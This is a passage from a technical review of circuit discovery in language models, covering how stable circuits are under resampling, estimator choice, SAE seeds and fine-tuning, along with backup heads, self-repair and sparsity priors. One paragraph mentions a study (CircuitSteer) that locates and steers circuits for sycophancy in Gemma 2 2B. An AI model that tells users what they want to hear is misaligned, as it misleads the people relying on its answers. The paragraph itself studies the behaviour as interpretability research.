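| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
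| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 21% | 18% |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 69% | 22% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 75% | 74% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |

Repeated discovery found exactly the same agreement circuit in GPT-2 small every time, so instability isn't inevitable. The agreement circuits found in Llama were unstable, but they also gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of prompts. Because none of them was a good circuit, their instability is little evidence of whether a model has several good circuits.

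Méloux and colleagues conclude from the averages that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the kind of prompt. The table makes that comparison risky. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a fresh dataset of the same size, so the two overlap columns would be similar if sampling noise were the only difference. Instead, the Llama circuits for indirect objects went from 66% error to 15%. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size or makeup of the datasets. The paraphrase average also omits the agreement prompts, which the team did not paraphrase.

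### When the settings change too

Changing the estimator's settings can produce nearly disjoint circuits. For Llama Instruct on the greater-than task, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 28 connections. Another version, which combined scores by median instead of sum and took replacement values from a contrasting prompt instead of using averages, returned 10. The two circuits shared three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the error rate is no basis for choosing between them.

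Two indirect-object circuits, one with six connections and the other with nine, shared one connection, giving an even lower index of 0.071. This pair is weaker evidence of rival explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the model's answer on 69% of prompts.

The Jaccard index can also be well below 1 when one circuit contains the other. Changing only the replacement values on the greater-than task gave a circuit of 16 connections, which had an index of 0.571 when compared with the 28-connection circuit. At those sizes, the index can be that high only if the larger circuit contains every connection in the smaller one. The two searches stopped at different points, and the index doesn't distinguish that from a difference in which connections matter.

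In GPT-2 small, the team varied the data and several settings together and collected 330 greater-than circuits. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of them, and only a handful in more than 80%. The most frequent, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. The circuits may therefore share a small, stable core of connections while the rest vary. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Jaccard index would not show this because it counts every connection equally.

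They also caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability. For GPT-2 small, the overlap scores sometimes fell into separate clusters. This could happen because the search switches between a few different circuits, or because a few connections are close to the cutoff. One way to tell these explanations apart is to improve the estimator and see how much variation remains.

### What a better estimator removes

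Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried this. They trace part of the variation to the formula that EAP-IG uses to score connections. EAP-IG moves the input in $K$ equal steps from the contrasting prompt to the original one. At each step it measures the gradient $g_k$, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the connection's activation $a$. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

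$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

This gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved equally far at each step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first has activation $x$ and adds $x$ to the output, contributing 1. The second has activation $a = x^2$ and adds $1.2a^2$, contributing 1.2. With very small steps, EAP-IG scores the branches 1 and 0.8, which puts them in the wrong order, while conductance scores them 1 and 1.2. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is the sum of their contributions. The proof doesn't cover parts that interact, such as the name movers and negative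 heads in GPT-2 small.

They tested both methods on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and compared the circuits in all six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were comparably faithful. Some of the variation under resampling therefore came from estimator error rather than from rival circuits.

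### When different prompts use different circuits

CEAP doesn't remove the variation that comes from rephrasing. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is real, because a model uses different circuits for different templates (sentence patterns with slots for the changing words). They took 1,000 prompts for a task, found a separate circuit for each, and compared them. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none across groups.

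This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because they compared circuits for whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. An average over a mixed dataset can be stable even when its prompts use different circuits, because every large sample contains about the same mix.

The extent of the rewording also matters. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in indirect-object prompts with new ones, such as "museum" and "key", and the measured effect of the most important head changed only from 1.02 to 1.07. The new prompts kept the same sentence pattern, so this was a much milder test than changing the pattern.

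A circuit's faithfulness score contains sampling noise, so a lower score on a new template doesn't necessarily mean the circuit has failed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated this noise by scoring the same circuit on two bootstrap samples of 200 prompts and measuring the gap between the scores. It repeated this 2,000 times for each variant of a task and took the 95th percentile of the gaps. The median across variants was 5.6 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points on a new template would usually be within the noise.

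Wu and colleagues conclude from the differences between templates that a circuit covering every version of a task may be unattainable, since a task can be written in endlessly many ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. The experiments don't establish that, because there may be endlessly many templates but only a few circuits, and the agreement templates fell into just two groups. An analyst could report both circuits and say which templates use each. The practical danger is an untested template. In one of their examples, the team patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs, but on another sentence the patch made the model favor singular verbs.

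Wu and colleagues found that small models trained to have few nonzero weights still used different circuits for different templates. Other researchers had trained these models on computer code. The circuits for different templates did overlap more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount on one of the two tasks tested. The extra overlap may therefore come from individual components being used for more unrelated tasks.

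### When the score exaggerates the failure

A circuit can also have a good faithfulness score on average and a terrible one on a particular prompt. Wu and colleagues consider this largely benign. They measure the full model's behavior $Q_G$ as the change in its preference between two answers when the contrasting prompt is replaced by the original, and $Q_{G'}$ is the same change when only the circuit is intact. The unfaithfulness score is

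$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}\right|$$

Suppose the circuit's behavior differs from the model's by 0.2. The score is 0.25 if $Q_G$ is 0.8 and $Q_{G'}$ is 0.6, but 20 if $Q_G$ is 0.01 and $Q_{G'}$ is 0.21. One agreement prompt in GPT-2 small scored about 20, while most prompts from the same template had low scores. Across prompts, the highest scores tended to occur when $Q_G$ was close to zero, where the absolute gap was usually smaller.

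Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. When a prompt produces a weak response, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute nearly as much as they usually do, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total. The circuit is therefore a less complete account of these prompts, although the effect it has to account for is very small.

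### Stable circuits that are not specific

Even a circuit that is found every time discovery is repeated may provide little information about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

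They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy. The table gives the results for EAP-IG and for relevance patching (RelP), which scores components with a modified gradient.

| Parts | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Extra damage from own circuit, EAP-IG | Extra damage from own circuit, RelP |
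|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Most of a circuit made of heads and blocks recurs from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as ablating its own. When circuits are made of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit does far more damage to it than ablating any other, but very little of the circuit recurs. One exception is the neuron circuit for indirect objects, whose ablation left accuracy on that task unchanged. Another is addition, where ablating the heads and blocks that were not in the other task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

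MLP blocks explain much of this pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of each EAP-IG circuit. Each model has 234 heads and MLP blocks, but only 26 are MLP blocks, so a circuit limited to about 23 parts will contain nearly the same blocks whatever the prompt, which almost guarantees high consistency.

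Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. When the components were heads and blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. An analyst who always used EAP-IG would see stable results and not learn that another reasonable method gives a quite different list of components.

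### Whether the features themselves come back

Many researchers use learned features because heads and blocks may be too coarse and neurons too fine. They obtain these features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature. In a preliminary test on one Gemma model, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits, with high specificity and low consistency.

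SAEs add another source of variation, because the dictionary depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. After nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret won't necessarily appear in a second run.

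Features in larger dictionaries tend to have fewer matches. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also used more features at a time.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from many more runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is not directly comparable with the figures of 30% and 42%, because this study used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and required only the weights for writing a feature back to match. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in 5% or fewer.

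The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Deleting them did much less harm to the model's predictions than deleting stable features, even though the team deleted four times as many to allow for their being active less often. The unstable share stopped falling at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens, so more data seems unlikely to eliminate it.

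Gerasimov and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles the null spaces in linear inverse problems. Unstable features from different runs lie in roughly the same low-dimensional region of the activations, but each run divides that region into different directions. They tested whether this could happen using artificial data built from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the data determined the plane but not the directions within it. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, though some unstable features in real models may have another cause.

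The type of SAE also affects stability. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position. An older type penalizes the sum of the feature strengths instead, and fewer than 1% of its features were unstable. But at similar sparsity, its reconstructions explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Cutoffs between seeds

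The rule that keeps only the strongest features adds to the differences between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) translated one seed's attribution graph into another's by writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary. An attribution graph lists how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. The translation scored 0.85, where 1 is an exact match. The score fell to 0.47 when Li kept only the features that the second SAE had selected as active.

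Most of the missing information was in features just below the selection cutoff. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, whereas restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Much of the disagreement between the two seeds therefore came from which features were selected, and the underlying connections were more alike than the final graphs.

Quantities that don't depend on a cutoff can vary less than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found feature circuits for toxic text and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma 2 2B. When the examples were resampled, the connections in the old and new circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The method steers the model by averaging the circuit's features into one direction per layer. These directions changed little, with average cosine similarities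 of 0.90 and 0.97, and steering with them had nearly the same effect each time. The comparison used only two seeds, but it suggests that changing a behavior may not require a stable list of connections, even though explaining it still does.

### Circuits after further training

So far the model has stayed the same while the data or the tools changed. Developers also keep training models after their initial release, and a circuit found beforehand may no longer apply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Their components were weight matrices. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the absolute changes in the effects of all its connections:

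$$D = \sum_{e} \left| I_e^{\text{after}} - I_e^{\text{before}} \right|$$

Here $I_e$ is the effect of connection $e$, and the published scores are rescaled to make tasks comparable. Circuits changed even on tasks the models had already mastered. Connections changed more in the attention layers than in the MLP blocks.

Some of that difference may be noise. Chen and colleagues also found circuits on separate random fifths of the data and compared the resulting rankings of connections. In a test on biology questions, the rankings correlated at 0.96 for MLP connections but only 0.78 for attention. Attention effects are therefore harder to estimate, and would probably appear to change more even if the model stayed the same. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much they vary from noise alone.

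The distance also doesn't distinguish a new circuit from a stronger version of the old one. If the effects of ten connections each rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the distance before rescaling is 1, even though the connections are the same. This matters because other researchers have found that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities or added a thin wrapper around existing abilities. In another study it cites, training on human preferences left an ability in place but bypassed it. Chen and colleagues report that many important components were replaced on one task, so strengthening can't explain all of their results.

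Fine-tuning can also shrink circuits. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the same search found circuits about half as large after ordinary fine-tuning as before it. Even if each smaller circuit lay entirely inside the original one, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.5.

Shifts like this are a problem for developers who locate a circuit and then train only its components. Chen and colleagues compared training 800 located components of Mistral 7B with training 800 chosen at random. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. They also tested making the model forget biology knowledge, which relies more on MLP blocks. The model got 73.6% of the questions wrong after training the located components and 71.6% after training the random ones.

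They then fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit, and went back to the starting point to train only those components. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic, but it isn't a practical method because the developer has to finish the training before finding out which parts to train.

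## Whether different circuits perform different computations

Repeated searches on resampled prompts can return quite different circuits for the same task in the same model. These circuits might describe different computations, or they might be different subsets of one mechanism with redundant components, in which case it matters little which one an analyst finds. Overlap scores can't distinguish these cases because they only compare which components the circuits contain.

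### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, reported in 2022, were the first known example of self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues found that before the eight heads took over the copying, four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. It measures a component's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the answer's score while every other component stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the score after ablation, when later components can respond. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late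 MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout causes compensation, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the ablation. The compensation was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. Some of it, perhaps up to 30%, came from normalization. Before computing its output scores, the model divides its summed activations by their size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division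 amplifies what remains.

They traced another part to neurons that cancel some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it looks as if a backup has supplied the missing 0.7.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. A single ablation can't distinguish a part that switches on in an emergency from one that was pushing back all along. They therefore varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps and measured how much each downstream part $r$ contributed to the right answer:

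$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. A part with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.7, the part contributes −0.2 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is absent, so it looks like a backup that has just switched on. A true backup's contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak and then jump.

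On true-or-false questions in four models, 68 of 81 downstream parts responded along such a line, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded this way, and all seven were counterweights. The other three remain unexplained. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at other strengths with a median error of 9% of its range. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, although other smooth curves might fit equally well. The team chose the 81 parts because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest of each network.

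Components often oppose one another even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo some of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

Some models appear to have both counterweights and backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia 410M. Backup heads contributed more, while suppression by the counterweight heads nearly disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so the removal must affect the backups at least partly through other components.

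### Why a head's effect depends on other heads

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head whose direct effect is 0.5 but whose ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If later components fully compensate for the loss of a head, its total effect is 0, and it is unclear whether to call the head irrelevant or important. Rushing and Nanda don't think this ruins circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation seldom changes which components are included in the circuit, though it is more likely to affect borderline ones.

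Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the dependence between heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Ablating the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also proved that activations and gradients from the intact model may be no better than single ablations for distinguishing a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

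Their method measures each head's effect in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the result isn't a general reaction to damage. The 0.941 isn't fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by their influence after the same kind of knockout. Stronger evidence comes from adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked them, which cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. To use the method, the analyst must already know the primary heads.

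This dependence also affects ACDC, because each connection it removes changes the measured effect of the remaining connections. If a model has several workable routes, a small difference between two sets of prompts can determine which route ACDC keeps.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits that look specialized perform different computations. Its main task is literal sequence copying. Given random tokens such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. Each prompt contains a five-token sequence, the target token, ten distracting tokens and then the five-token sequence again.

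The rule is the same whichever tokens appear, so the team could change the input without changing the task. They sorted lowercase words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data, matched the bands for word length, and built each prompt from a single band. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The team ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

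Two results initially suggest that the circuits are specialized. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words.

To find out whether the differences matter, the team started with the strict core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. Connections that perform a computation specific to rare words should raise accuracy mainly on rare words.

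| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped nearly as much on other bands as on their own, while the same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. In the 1.4B model, fewer than 30% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band. But across the five models, circuits did about as well on the prompts from another search as on the prompts from their own search, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

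By itself, the strict core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model. A looser core, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. The circuits therefore share most of what they need for the task, although few connections appear in all of them.

The table still shows a small advantage, about 2 or 3 points, on a circuit's own band, and it was statistically significant in every model. The team attributes this advantage to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced outputs with zeros. But zero ablation also reduced the three larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. Whole circuits also transferred better from rarer bands to more common ones. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on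 the two more common ones, while circuits found on the common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. The extra connections in the rare-word circuits probably explain this.

### Same behavior or same algorithm

Transfer across bands shows that the circuits aren't specialized by word frequency, but they could still use different algorithms. In the hand-built XOR network, {p, q} and {s, t} compute XOR in different ways, yet both would pass a transfer test however an analyst divided the four inputs into groups.

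The best evidence that the circuits in Pythia use a common algorithm is which heads they share. Earlier research described a two-step copying mechanism. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism belongs to the strict core. Many of the connections specific to one band involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

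The team also ran interchange interventions. They replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points from the rate for swaps within a band.

They did find that the prediction settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61% to 72%). The same circuit can apparently take more layers to produce an answer for some inputs than for others.

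### A task with two real rules

A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the tests can detect a difference when one exists. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt, as before, or ignore it and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks.

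The tests detected the difference in all six. The average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly to new prompts, while the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. However, the contrast between attention and MLP blocks is very coarse, so the control shows that the tests can detect entirely separate routes, but not that they would detect two slightly different ways of copying.

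The team repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number, and found another 75 circuits. Connections specific to one band were again 94% to 99% as helpful on other bands as on their own, and the looser core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. However, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band, so there was little apparent specialization to explain. This is therefore mainly a second case of different circuits doing the same job. The team did not repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

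The study has other limits. It relies mainly on ACDC. A check with EAP-IG found no consistent own-band advantage, although EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to reach even half of the model's accuracy. The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all token positions at once, so the study would miss a difference between two bands that use the same connection at different positions. The study also did not test whether different bands use different features inside the same component. The choice of pruning threshold is less of a concern. Moving to the next looser or stricter threshold changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three, but changed the ratio of the gain on other bands to the gain on a circuit's own band by at most 5.5 percentage points.

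### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether we detect a difference between two circuits also depends on how we test them. Suppose head $u$ sends its output to heads $v$ and $w$, and the circuit includes only the connection from $u$ to $v$. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and ablates the one from $u$ to $w$. Source-level evaluation keeps both, because it preserves everything $u$ sends if the circuit includes any of $u$'s connections.

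A second circuit that contained only the connection from $u$ to $w$ would get the same source-level score, because both tests run the same network. A circuit can also get credit for connections it doesn't include. In Pythia 1.4B, the strict core scored about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 points. In Pythia 70M, the gap was 22 points.

The 85-point figure is for the strict core, a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits have much less room for inflation, because in the four larger models they already kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy at the edge level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends edge-level scores as the main measure of faithfulness, which is right when the claim is about connections. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for a claim that names only heads, but a high score then supports the heads with all their outgoing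 connections, not a particular path between them.

### When a head passes the tests but not the role

The Pythia study warns against assuming that different parts do different work. The opposite mistake is to assume that a part does the work assigned to it because it passes the usual tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The study separates four properties:

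- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages the behavior.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Reversal:** putting back the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed likely to control whether the model added or subtracted times. It was the top head in a set of five. Ablating the set typically made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely and did much less damage on other kinds of question. The head's output contained readable information about the task, and restoring that output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating the head.

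Quirke then took the head's output from a question about a time several hours later and put it into a question about a time several hours earlier. This made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times as likely, but a control patch from another prompt that also asked for subtraction made it about 3.8 times as likely. The control can't have told the model to switch to addition, so the head was probably moving general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

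Other heads failed the transfer test more clearly. On questions about digits, restoring one Llama head's output repaired all the damage from ablating it, yet moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability of that prompt's answer by only 0.001. In the main results, all eight heads or sets of heads whose output mattered while the model read the prompt failed the test.

The heads may still play a part in choosing the operation despite these failures. Moving one head's output leaves every other component working on the original question, and those components may outweigh it. The positive controls don't rule this out. In Qwen, adding a known task direction to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same direction never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Such an override did work in a small trained transformer, but with only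 one of three random seeds, and the intervention did not involve individual heads. Quirke also ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

Quirke's controls suggest a weakness in the frequency-band swaps too. Those swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia 410M, where the model may already have computed its answer. Swapping that answer between prompts would work even if the model had computed it differently for rare and common words. The shared heads and the transfer of connections between bands are therefore stronger evidence for one copying mechanism than the swaps are.

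## Adding a prior: sparsity, voting and trained-in structure

Several circuits can pass the same tests, so an analyst who wants to report one needs a reason to choose it. Most discovery methods have a built-in preference for fewer components. Researchers have also tried preferring components that survive changes in the data, preferring circuits that resemble known ones, and training networks to have simple circuits. All of these are priors, and each can pick out a circuit even when its assumption about the network is wrong.

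### Preferring small circuits

ACDC and edge attribution patching keep circuits small with a cutoff on each connection's effect. Newer methods learn which parts to keep. In the version that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, developed at OpenAI, every part has a trainable switch, and training sets the switches to minimize

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

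where $k$ is the number of parts switched on. If the parts' effects add up, a part stays on only if it lowers the task loss by more than $\lambda$. An on-off switch gives training no slope to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It found much smaller circuits than simply keeping the parts with the highest gradient scores.

Whether a description of a computation counts as small depends on the units it uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

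A size penalty doesn't make the answer unique. Chen and colleagues added a second penalty, on connections that earlier searches had used, and looked for alternative circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the network. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The two shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

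Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. This is odd because the model without the smaller circuit still contains all but 96 of the larger one's connections. Either those 96 are essential, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the second case, the intact model couldn't use the larger circuit as a backup.

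Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections. When they excluded any one of the three and searched again, they still found good circuits, so none of them was indispensable. Like their theorem, this result depends on a lenient test.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a smaller exhaustive search in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question takes two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first-step question, which usually changed the model's preference from Scar to Simba. It then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. Two minimal subsets had no neuron in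 common in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These counts are lower limits, because neurons outside the 12 might supply further alternatives. Alternatives were less common when the model was confident of its original answer, although the study chose its cutoff for "confident" after looking at some of the data.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

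A small circuit can also follow a rule that the model doesn't. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, applied learned switches to small transformers that were trained on short stories and had mostly zero weights. One task was to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second name" always gave the same answer.

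Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached a low loss. On sentences whose two names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had apparently captured the second rule, which the model can't be relying on.

The search even found circuits for a nonsensical task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 parts for a similar loss.

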